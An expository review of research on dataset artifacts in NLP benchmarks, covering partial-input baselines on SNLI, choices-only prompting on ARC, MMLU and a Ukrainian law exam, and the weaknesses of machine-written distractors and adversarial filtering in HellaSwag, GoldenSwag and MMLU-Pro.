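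Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests that the cues helped, although some of the hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons. But the hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using something else, either subtler cues or the premise.

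A model can use the premise without understanding it. Feng and colleagues' code-word experiment showed that a dataset can hide its cues from any partial-input baseline, and they found a natural example in SNLI. They trained a BERT-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, enough to solve 15% of the pairs the classifier had missed.

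In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the added noun is "camera", and the label is contradiction. The word "camera" doesn't imply that the boy isn't crying, but the children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras, so the classifier could learn that "camera" and "crying" together usually mean a contradiction. A model that is given both sentences can use this pattern, which a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect. Adversarial filtering has a similar limit, because it discards only the items that a chosen model can solve, and the remaining items may contain cues that the model couldn't detect.

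Changing the premise tests more directly whether a model uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, so the pairs were likely to contain cues. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer both times. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which put the girl in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment.

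RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, labeled an average of 73% of the 300 edited pairs correctly. A word-counting model that saw both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, even though its training data was full of cues that would have let it predict labels from the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the model to a person who learns from examples that make cheating possible but may still learn the task properly.

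Their title overstates the results, though. RoBERTa had scored 91% on the normal test. They describe its accuracy on the edited pairs as consistently above 70%, which is true of five of the six changes of label, but it was right only 42% of the time when a neutral pair became an entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, and RoBERTa probably still treated these as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed them.

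In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea. They took pairs that a model had labeled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from an unrelated pair. The right label is then almost always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They left out SNLI because its captions are so alike that two random ones often seem to describe the same person and can easily contradict each other.

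The results depended on the dataset. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers in only 47% to 82% of cases, while models trained on RTE, an older and smaller inference dataset, did so in at least 97%. A high score on partial input didn't reliably predict which models would ignore the rest of the input. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, one partial-input model scored 98.5%, yet models trained on the full input almost always changed their answers when the input changed.

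More varied training data helped when models did neglect the premise. Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to MultiNLI's training set, and the T5-large model then changed its answer in 99.7% of cases, up from 71.5%. Its accuracy on the normal test stayed at 89.3%.

Elazar and colleagues prompted GPT-3 instead of training it, and the result showed the opposite trend. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer in 92.9% of the MultiNLI cases. With three sets of examples, the figure fell to 62.0%, although accuracy on the normal test improved. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized some of the test pairs, which would also produce high accuracy on the originals and poor results on the altered ones.

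*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested SNLI itself with premises that gave no useful information. With these premises, RoBERTa was 23.3 percentage points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it did worse than chance. Together with the results for edited premises, this suggests that RoBERTa used the premise when it was informative and otherwise relied on patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses.

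## ARC and MMLU with the question removed

Most ARC and MMLU items come from real exams, so their writers weren't composing sentences to fit a label, as SNLI's crowdworkers were. Prompted language models still pick the correct answer far more often than chance when they see only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger investigated how in *Artifacts or Abduction*, and two of them returned to the problem in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning.

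### Prompting with the options alone

The 2024 experiments used four open models, Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and the much smaller Phi-2. A choices-only prompt begins with solved examples, each with four options and the letter of the correct one, but no question. It then lists the options of a new item, and the model has to give a letter. The researchers gave 25 examples for ARC, 5 for each MMLU subject and 10 for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. They compared each score with a majority baseline, the score from always giving the letter that is most often correct.

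The models beat this baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag. A machine wrote HellaSwag's wrong options, and a model trained on the options alone also does well on it. Larger versions of Llama 2 scored higher than smaller ones, so the ability seems to increase with model size.

### Testing for memory

One possible explanation is memorization. To test this, the researchers wrote three prompts that include the question but make the options useless. The first repeats the correct answer as all four options, the second leaves the options blank, and the third omits them. The model still has to give a letter, so it can beat the baseline only by remembering which letter was correct. Only one of the scores beat the baseline, and by a small margin.

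This rules out rote memory of whole items as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out partial memory. One ARC item asks which piece of trash decays fastest, and the correct answer is option D, "An apple core". A model that remembers the apple core but not the letter would fail all three prompts, yet it could still recognize the apple core in a list of options.

### Judging one option at a time

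Another possibility is that some options simply look right, whatever the other three are. The researchers tested this by showing the models a single option, again without the question, and asking whether it was true or false. To compare the results with ordinary accuracy, they converted each model's four judgments on an item into a score. If the model marks m of the four options as true, the score is

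- 1/4 if m = 0, since the model would have to guess
- 0 if the key is not among the m options
- 1/m if it is

For example, a model that marks both the apple core and the glass bottle as true gets 1/2. The rule keeps the chance level at 25%. If a model marks m options as true at random, it includes the key with probability m/4 and then earns 1/m, so its expected score is 1/4 for any m.

On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged one option at a time than when they saw all four. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger concluded that preferences for single options don't fully explain choices-only accuracy, and that the models probably compare the options with one another. The results on HellaSwag were less clear, because Mixtral and Phi-2 did better there with one option at a time, perhaps because the options are long and four are a lot to handle at once. The researchers left Falcon out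 because it scored near the baseline when judging single options.

The yes-or-no format may have hidden some of the differences in the probabilities the models assigned to the options. Suppose a model assigns the key a 40% chance of being right and each distractor 20%. It will mark all four as false and score 25%, but it would choose the key every time if given the four together. The models could therefore have done better with the full list even if they assessed each option on its own and then picked the most likely one.

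### How common the options are in text

An option could be attractive on its own because people write about it a lot. Zotos and colleagues picked the option with the most Wikipedia passages and beat guessing by 0.9 points on three-option biopsychology questions, 5.9 on four-option ones, 2.4 on immunopharmacology questions and 9.0 on SciQ, a public set of science questions. All of these are factual questions, where the effect should be strongest, and none come from ARC or MMLU.

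The gain also depended on the source of the distractors. When Qwen3-80B wrote new ones for SciQ, the rule beat guessing by 14.0 points. With distractors from Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, it did about 5 points worse than guessing. The choice of text mattered too. In a larger, more mixed collection that included news and forum threads, the keys were not consistently more common than the distractors.

Terms that are common in text aren't necessarily familiar to people. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 people the options without the questions and asked which term the public would be most likely to recognize. If anything, people tended to pick terms that were less common in Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that writers leave out what everyone knows, and cite a Google Books count in which "green banana" appeared far more often than "yellow banana".

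This is a weak explanation of choices-only accuracy. Recent models beat chance on ARC by about 20 to 30 points, much more than the rule does at its best on questions written by people. Zotos and colleagues also didn't test whether language models prefer the more common option. Their rule retrieves passages using all the options at once, so it doesn't judge each option separately and may favor the one closest to what the options have in common, much as convergence does.

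### Guessing the missing question

The third explanation in *Artifacts or Abduction* is question inference, in which the model works out what the question must have been and answers that. The researchers had the model write a question that would fit the four options, then answer its own question with the options in view. As a control, they repeated the second step with a question from another item chosen at random.

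The models did better with the question they had guessed than with a random one in 11 of 12 cases, so the guesses contained useful information. On ARC and MMLU, the two-step method scored about as well as the ordinary choices-only prompt.

The researchers then read 100 of Llama 2's guesses at the missing ARC questions, 50 that led to the correct answer and 50 that led to a wrong one. In 43 of the 50 successes, at least one option answered the guessed question. In 18 of those 43 (42%), the guess had the same meaning as the original question, though never the same wording. None of the guesses that led to a wrong answer matched the original question's meaning. Falcon's and Mixtral's guesses matched it in 38% of such successes, and Phi-2's in 18%.

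These are some of the guesses, with the key listed first among the options:

| Original question | Options | Model's guess | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these will decay fastest if thrown away? | apple core, glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle | Which is most likely to be biodegradable? | Same question, right answer |
| Which system helps keep the body at 98.6°F? | endocrine, skeletal, digestive, reproductive | Which system produces hormones? | Different question, right answer |
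| Which part of a pond gives small fish shelter? | rocks, water, frogs, soil | Which is a nonliving part of an ecosystem? | Different question, right answer |
| Which is least likely to let electricity flow? | plastic, aluminum, copper, water | Which is the best conductor? | Different question, wrong answer (copper) |

The pond item was partly luck, since water and soil aren't alive either. In the last item, the model identified the topic but got the question backwards.

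For a separate sample of 100 guessed questions, one of the researchers looked up the answer to each, so that Llama 2's mistakes in answering them wouldn't affect the score. Of these questions, 28 matched the original and always led to the correct answer, and 15 had no answer among the options. The other 57 had an answer among the options but didn't match the original, and they earned an average of 0.293 points each. The total is 28 + 57 × 0.293, or about 45 points out of 100, mostly from the matches. The researchers note that 0.293 is above the chance level of 0.25, but with only 57 items the difference could easily be luck.

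These results don't show that a model silently guesses the question when it gets an ordinary choices-only prompt. If it did, choices-only prompting and explicitly guessing the question first should succeed on the same items. Agreement between the two methods was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.32 and was as low as 0.15 for Falcon on MMLU. The models can guess the question, but they probably also use other strategies when they see only the choices.

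### Models that reason before answering

Newer models can write out their reasoning, which gives researchers another way to look for strategies. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 fields. The prompts had no solved examples and told the models to use "any strategy necessary". Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning first.

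All the models scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, which is 41% after the standard correction for guessing. The choices-only scores of six other models show how little reasoning added:

| Model | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
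| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

When models saw only the answer choices, reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When they also saw the question, it helped significantly in 25. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made it write far more but only slightly improved its score without the question.

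The models kept guessing even when "I don't know" was added as a fifth option. The addition lowered the choices-only score in 17 of 24 comparisons, but never by more than 5 points. The wording of the prompt had a somewhat larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 7 points lower on ARC with a standard prompt from an evaluation library, and the researchers found that drops like this came mainly from models declining to answer.

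### Five strategies

To see how the models chose, Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces on ARC items, some that led to the key and some that didn't. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3. One researcher sorted them by strategy, and a second labeled 20 of them independently and agreed 93% of the time. They found five strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
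| Recalling a fact | "Need energy to survive" is true of every living thing |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders don't eat grass, and rabbits don't eat mice |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the four resources are non-renewable |
| Guessing the question | It must be about the best way to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number and the only one with a 5 in it |

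The researchers consider only the last one clearly problematic. The others use knowledge or skills that the items are meant to test, or go beyond them.

A single trace can combine a pattern, a guessed question and a search for the odd one out. In one such trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminum as the only metal, so either could be the odd one out. It then assessed which a teacher would be more likely to ask about, settled on "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. Whether such a trace counts as shallow depends largely on whether the property that sets the option apart is part of the subject being tested.

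On ARC, the odds of choosing the correct answer were roughly half as high when the model used a shallow cue. On MMLU, using one made no significant difference. On both benchmarks, the models guessed the missing question about as often when they failed as when they succeeded, but their guesses were right much more often when they succeeded. When a model guessed a question on ARC, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

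The 83% isn't directly comparable with the 42% from 2024, because the older models had to guess a question for every item, while guessing was optional for the newer ones.

One item shows how a shallow cue can give away an answer and how a test maker might remove it. The question is which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, meaning one that gives off heat. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which also burns fuel but belongs in a kitchen. This time the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle because the other three options have to do with heating or preserving food.

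The repair follows the item-writing rule that options should be alike in content. But the model still picked the odd one out, which was now a distractor. If test makers changed every item this way, the odd one out would always be wrong, which would also be a cue. This example is only one item, and the researchers didn't test the method on a whole benchmark.

### How far to trust the traces

A reasoning trace isn't necessarily an accurate account of how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. First, they compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. Most models kept the same answer far more often than expected by chance. Second, GPT-5 identified the chosen option from the reasoning trace more than 90% of the time. Third, they altered the options of 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the correct option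 or replacing an option with "banana". The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

The checks show that the traces fit the answers and mention glaring oddities, but not that the reasoning caused the answers. A model that picked an option first and then made up a justification would easily pass the first two checks. The third check used obvious changes, so it can't establish that a model would mention a faint cue, such as a slight difference in length. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence" of how a model could succeed.

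This matters for the 83% figure because a model that settles on the key for some other reason, then writes a question that the key would answer, will often match the original question. The two-step experiment from 2024 is less open to this objection because the model had to write the question before choosing an answer, although it could already see the options. Another reason for caution is that reasoning had only a small effect on the scores, so the models achieved most of their choices-only accuracy without writing anything down first.

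Contamination also remains possible. None of the guessed questions was identical to the original, but a model can retain a question's content from training without retaining its exact wording.

### Options that are complete statements

Some questions are easy to guess from their answer options. One ARC question is "Which is a fact about penguins?", and the options are four sentences about penguins, including that they make great pets and that they can live in freezing temperatures. Phi-2 guessed the question, though anyone who knows about penguins can pick the true sentence without it.

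Professional exams often have options that can reveal the answer without the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option items from a Ukrainian exam for appellate judges. One asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code will recognize the first phrase as law and the second as invented, even without the question.

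Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in eight random orders per item, and the model chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time. It was right in all eight orders on 11.8% of the items, while guessing would produce almost none. It was wrong in all eight on 29.3%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the options often led it consistently to a distractor.

Some of the scores above chance came from position bias. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, but it answered "A" on 92% of the items, and A is the correct answer more often than any other letter. Ovcharov corrected for this by moving the correct answer to each position in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy when the correct answer is at A equals the share of items on which it answers "A", and the same holds for the other letters. The four accuracies then add up to 100% and average 25%,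 so any average above that must come from the content of the options.

Removing the items that one model could solve didn't stop a better model from solving many of the rest. Ovcharov dropped every item that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders, which left 8,128 items. Haiku's score on these fell to 20.4%, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5%. Of 18 other models tested on the remaining items, 14 were within about 3 points of chance after correcting for position. The four that did clearly better were all recent and capable, which fits the idea that they recognized correct law.

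Ovcharov also checked whether a text search could find the key, in case it was quoted from a statute. A search through 280,059 legal texts scored 12.8%, and Ovcharov concluded that quotation wasn't the explanation. But that score counts an item as wrong whenever the search didn't single out one option, which happened about 80% of the time. If it guessed at random on those items, the search would score about 33%, not far below Haiku. Ovcharov's conclusion has better support from a comparison in which neither Haiku nor another Claude model was clearly more accurate on items whose keys quoted a statute, though it covered fewer than 200 items.

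The same test gave scores at chance on LEXam, another set of law exam questions. LEXam's options are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the stem and are meaningless without them.

### Is guessing the question a flaw?

In *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flawed items, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) count a correct choices-only answer as a shortcut only if the question the model guesses doesn't match the real one. Many other researchers treat any choices-only success as a sign of a bad benchmark. In the paper's example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three don't break down, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. Balepur and colleagues argue that a model that does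 this has in effect answered the original item.

The apple core example supports their view. To guess that the question is about decay, a model has to know that apple cores rot and that glass, metal and plastic don't, which is what the item tests. Such a model would very likely have answered correctly if it had seen the question, so being able to answer without it doesn't inflate its normal score. Powers and Wilson made a similar argument about students who worked out the theme of a missing passage.

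Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that a model can't know what it is answering if it doesn't see the question, so any accuracy above chance makes it less certain that the benchmark measures the ability to answer questions. In their view, a multiple-choice item requires a model to separate a right answer from wrong ones, whereas users usually want it to produce an answer without options.

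Another problem is that the guess can depend on knowledge of exams. In the example with oil, coal, trees and aluminum, the model knew that trees are renewable and that aluminum is a metal, and it chose between them by considering which question was more common in teaching. The 1965 taxonomy of testwiseness would put this under considering the author's intent. If the question had been about metals, the model would have earned nothing for the same knowledge of resources. The endocrine system example is worse, because the model got credit for an item about body temperature when it had only shown that it knew where hormones come from.

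How serious this is depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model knows a set of facts, correctly guessing the missing question is reasonable evidence that the model knows the fact in that item. It is much weaker evidence that the model could have produced the answer on its own. An incorrect guess is hardly evidence of either, and most of Llama 2's guesses were incorrect.

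The rule in *BenchMarker* is a sensible compromise, but it will miss some flaws. A model can pick the odd one out and then invent a question that happens to match the original. An item like the one about penguins will also pass, since any model can guess its question, even though the stem is barely needed to find the answer.

As with SNLI, a model that can answer without seeing part of an item may still use that part when it is present. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found that 12 models ranked in almost the same order on items built so that the options alone didn't help, which suggests that the best models didn't rank highest because of cues in the options.

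## HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro: wrong options written by machines

In an ordinary exam item, the same person writes the key and the distractors. In HellaSwag, people wrote the keys and a language model wrote all the distractors, and in MMLU-Pro a language model wrote many of them. Any difference in how the two sources write then helps predict which option is correct, whether it is obvious, like bad grammar, or faint, like a preference for common words.

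Suppose that 30% of machine-written endings contain a grammatical slip, compared with 10% of human ones. A classifier sees one ending at a time, half of them human, and calls an ending machine-written if it contains a slip. It is right about 30% of the machine endings and 90% of the human ones, or 60% overall. The best accuracy that any classifier could reach on this task is

1/2 + D/2,

where D is the total variation distance between the two sources, meaning the largest difference between them in how often they produce any given kind of text. Here the slips alone give a difference of 0.2. D is 0 if the sources write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. Nobody can calculate D for real prose, but a classifier that reliably beats chance shows that it is above 0.

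### Adversarial filtering

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to remove such differences automatically in *SWAG*, a test of common sense built from captions of videos and films. A model reads one caption and the first words of the next, then chooses among four endings. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The correct ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong endings is that she sits on a bench as her sister plays with a doll.

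The keys are the real captions. For the distractors, a language model wrote 1,023 endings for each context, and the researchers assigned nine of them to each item to begin with. They then repeated four steps, which they called adversarial filtering:

1. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
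3. In each test item, find the generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one.
4. Replace two of these with unused endings that the classifier finds more convincing.

The split changes every round, so every item is eventually in the test part. The classifier combined four simple models that used features of style, such as an ending's length, word choice and predictability. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then checked the items, and the researchers dropped generated endings that were gibberish or that a worker preferred to the real one.

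SWAG has 113,000 items, on which a majority vote of five people scored 88% and the best model 59.2%. A word-counting classifier that saw only the endings got 29.0%, where chance is 25%. The same kind of classifier had got 67.0% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. But a stronger model reached about 43% on SWAG from the endings alone, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

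### How SWAG fell and HellaSwag replaced it

BERT reached 86% on SWAG soon afterwards. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that much of this accuracy came from the endings alone. BERT scored 86.7% with the context and 74.8% when they trained and tested it without the context. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the 59.2% that the best model in the original SWAG experiments scored with the context and the words in order.

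HellaSwag then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, no matter how many rounds the filtering ran. Filtering can only choose among the endings it is given, and BERT could recognize nearly all of these as machine-written. When GPT, a stronger language model, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

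HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the distractors and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. Longer machine-written endings were easier to detect. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on WikiHow items with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. HellaSwag used two-sentence endings for WikiHow. On the finished set of 70,000 items, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%.

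BERT's final score was above chance partly because the items were changed to make them fair to people. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the video captions, but people scored only 60%, because many of the generated endings made sense. Crowdworkers flagged these endings for replacement. This raised people's accuracy to 94%, but BERT's final score on these items was about 52%. Endings that fool a classifier are often plausible, so removing the plausible ones also makes the items easier for the classifier.

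The protection also depends on the model that does the filtering. When a smaller version of BERT filtered the WikiHow items, the larger version scored 63% on them. HellaSwag was therefore likely to become easier as models improved, even if they didn't get better at common sense.

### AFLite: removing items instead of options

Adversarial filtering needs a large supply of spare distractors and a new round of training at every step. *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a benchmark of sentences with ambiguous references, used a variant called AFLite that needs neither. AFLite deletes whole items instead of replacing their distractors, so it also works on existing datasets.

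A large model first turns every item into a list of numbers. For *WinoGrande*, this was a version of RoBERTa trained on 6,000 of the 53,000 items, which the researchers then threw away. Next, AFLite trains many simple linear classifiers, each on a different random subset, and has each one predict the answers to items outside its subset. An item's score is

score = (times predicted correctly) / (times predicted).

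*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models work out the order of events, trained 20 such classifiers and deleted items that scored above 0.8. If 10 of the classifiers predicted an item and 9 got it right, it would score 0.9 and be deleted.

The reasoning is that a linear classifier is too simple to answer an item from its meaning, so one that succeeds must be using an artifact. This is plausible but not certain, because the numbers come from a large model and may already encode some of that meaning. An advantage of the method is that it works without anyone knowing what the artifact is. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite removed items with artifacts that researchers hadn't yet identified.

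### HellaSwag without the context

In 2024, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger got 58.5% on HellaSwag from Llama 2 by prompting it with the endings alone. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, tested ten newer models in two ways. The first doesn't ask the model anything. It calculates how probable the model finds each ending, using the average

L = (1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | everything before yₜ),

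where y₁ to yₙ are the ending's tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. The ending with the highest L counts as the model's answer, so the model never compares the endings. The second method shows the model all four and asks for the number of the best one.

| Model | Method | With context | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | asked for a number | 92% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B | asked for a number | 86% | 50% |
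| OLMo 2 32B | probability | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | probability | 84% | 62% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | probability | 70% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | probability | 62% | 47% |
| Pythia 1B | probability | 46% | 37% |

Without the context, all ten models chose the right ending on 18% of the items. If they had guessed independently, this would have happened on about one item in a million.

Poor distractors explain some of this. Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check 10,042 items, and it found at least one nonsensical distractor in 84.5% of them but a nonsensical key in only 1.5%. Each item has three distractors, so if the nonsense is spread independently, about 46% of distractors are nonsensical, and someone who crossed those out and guessed among the remaining endings would score about 44%. However, Claude was told which ending was the key, which may have made it less likely to label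 keys as nonsensical.

The length of the endings also matters. When shown the context, Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered 72% of the items where the correct ending was the longest and 59% of those where a distractor was longest.

On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the context was removed. Many of these answers were wrong, so memorized answer keys can't be the main reason. Chizhov and colleagues concluded that the context plays no decisive role in most items and that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure common sense. The second conclusion is too strong if it means that the context makes no difference to the score. When asked for a number, Qwen 2.5 32B missed 30% of the items without the context, but it got about five in six of those right with it. The problem is that a model can earn most of its score without using the context.

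### GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues then selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag. They removed items with grammatical errors, nonsensical contexts or keys, several good endings, or endings of very different lengths. Finally, they removed every item that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 items, 98.2% of them from WikiHow. Without the context, the small models now scored below chance.

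This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last filter selected items that these same models tended to get wrong. A better test would use a model that played no part in the selection and can learn what the remaining items have in common.

Chandak and colleagues ran such a test on several benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the key from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training items if it had any and half of its test items if it didn't, then scored the model on items it hadn't seen. It got 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, so by this measure the corrected subset was worse than the original.

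A model with no training on the dataset picks the ending that seems most plausible, so prompting it can miss cues that a trained classifier would find. If machine-written endings are punctuated differently from human ones, for example, the untrained model hasn't learned to link that difference to wrong answers. A classifier trained on many labeled examples can learn which differences indicate a right or wrong ending. It could even learn to avoid the most plausible ending if that ending is usually wrong.

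GoldenSwag's filters removed many items whose key was the most plausible text, but in the items that remained, people had still written the keys and GPT the distractors. Length might explain why the score went up. WikiHow endings average 41 tokens, compared with 13 for the video captions, which gives a classifier more text for telling human writing from GPT's. This is only a guess, since BERT did worse on the WikiHow items than on the captions in 2019.

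### Ten options instead of four

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU. One change was to add distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo, which raised the number of options from four to ten and lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%. If the new distractors had been as convincing as the old ones, a classifier that saw only the options should have done much worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

Chandak and colleagues' classifier got 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. The standard correction for guessing gives

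- MMLU: (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.19
- MMLU-Pro: (0.41 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.34

The corrected score nearly doubled, so the added options made the key easier to detect relative to blind guessing. A hypothetical classifier that discarded all six added options, then did as well on the other four as it does on MMLU, would score 39%, about the same as the real one. This suggests that the six new distractors did almost nothing to lower the real classifier's score. The comparison is rough, because MMLU-Pro also has items that aren't in MMLU.

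In two of the MMLU-Pro items that the classifier got right, the cue is easy to see. The first is about which cell components bacteria lack. The correct answer lists six structures, while most of the wrong options list three. The second is about a change in entropy. Nine options are numbers with the unit J/K, and the correct answer is "0" with no unit.

The other benchmarks with machine-written options show the same weakness:

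| Benchmark | Options | Trained on options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |

The questions in MMMU-Pro are about images, and the classifier was given neither the image nor the question. The benchmark's makers had first removed questions that text-only language models could answer, so this is another case where a filter based on prompting missed a lot that a trained classifier could find. But the 51% may be somewhat too high, because Chandak and colleagues pooled two versions of the benchmark that share questions. If the same item appeared in both training and testing, the classifier could have memorized its answer.

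The classifier also scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, including the keys, so a difference between human and machine style can't explain this result. The more likely cause is that writing a wrong answer is a different task from writing a right one, as with the Story Cloze endings. Having one model write all the options is therefore not enough to hide the key.

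### Training on the test set

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should look for these regularities before releasing a benchmark. They study questions about images and videos, where the usual check is to prompt a model without the image or video. This shows what the model can already answer, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark.

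Their method splits the test items into five parts. It trains a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of four parts, without the pictures, and scores it on the fifth. This is repeated until each part has been held out once, so every item has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. For multiple-choice items, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Subtracting the same model's score before training shows how much of the score comes from training on the other test items.

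| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and similar) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| MMStar (selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |

The large gains are on the two benchmarks whose questions come from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. Dishwashers hardly vary in size, so a model can estimate the size of one in a VSI-Bench video without watching the video.

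Prompting alone would have missed some of these patterns. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice items (25.5), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. Training hardly helped on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably from general knowledge, which deleting items with learnable patterns wouldn't prevent.

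Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite for benchmarks that do have such patterns. Their version removes the items with the highest scores in batches and retrains after each batch, because removing some items can make others predictable. They judged the results by the gap between a model's scores with and without the video, and compared each pruned version with one made by removing the same number of items at random.

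Filters written by hand worked better than the automatic procedure. They removed 54% of VSI-Bench, including questions whose answer was close to the average for that kind of object. A video model trained on similar questions then scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. When the automatic procedure ran separately within each type of question and removed the same share, the gap was 14.1 to 14.7 points. A less targeted run, which removed 19.5% of the questions, did hardly better than random removal.

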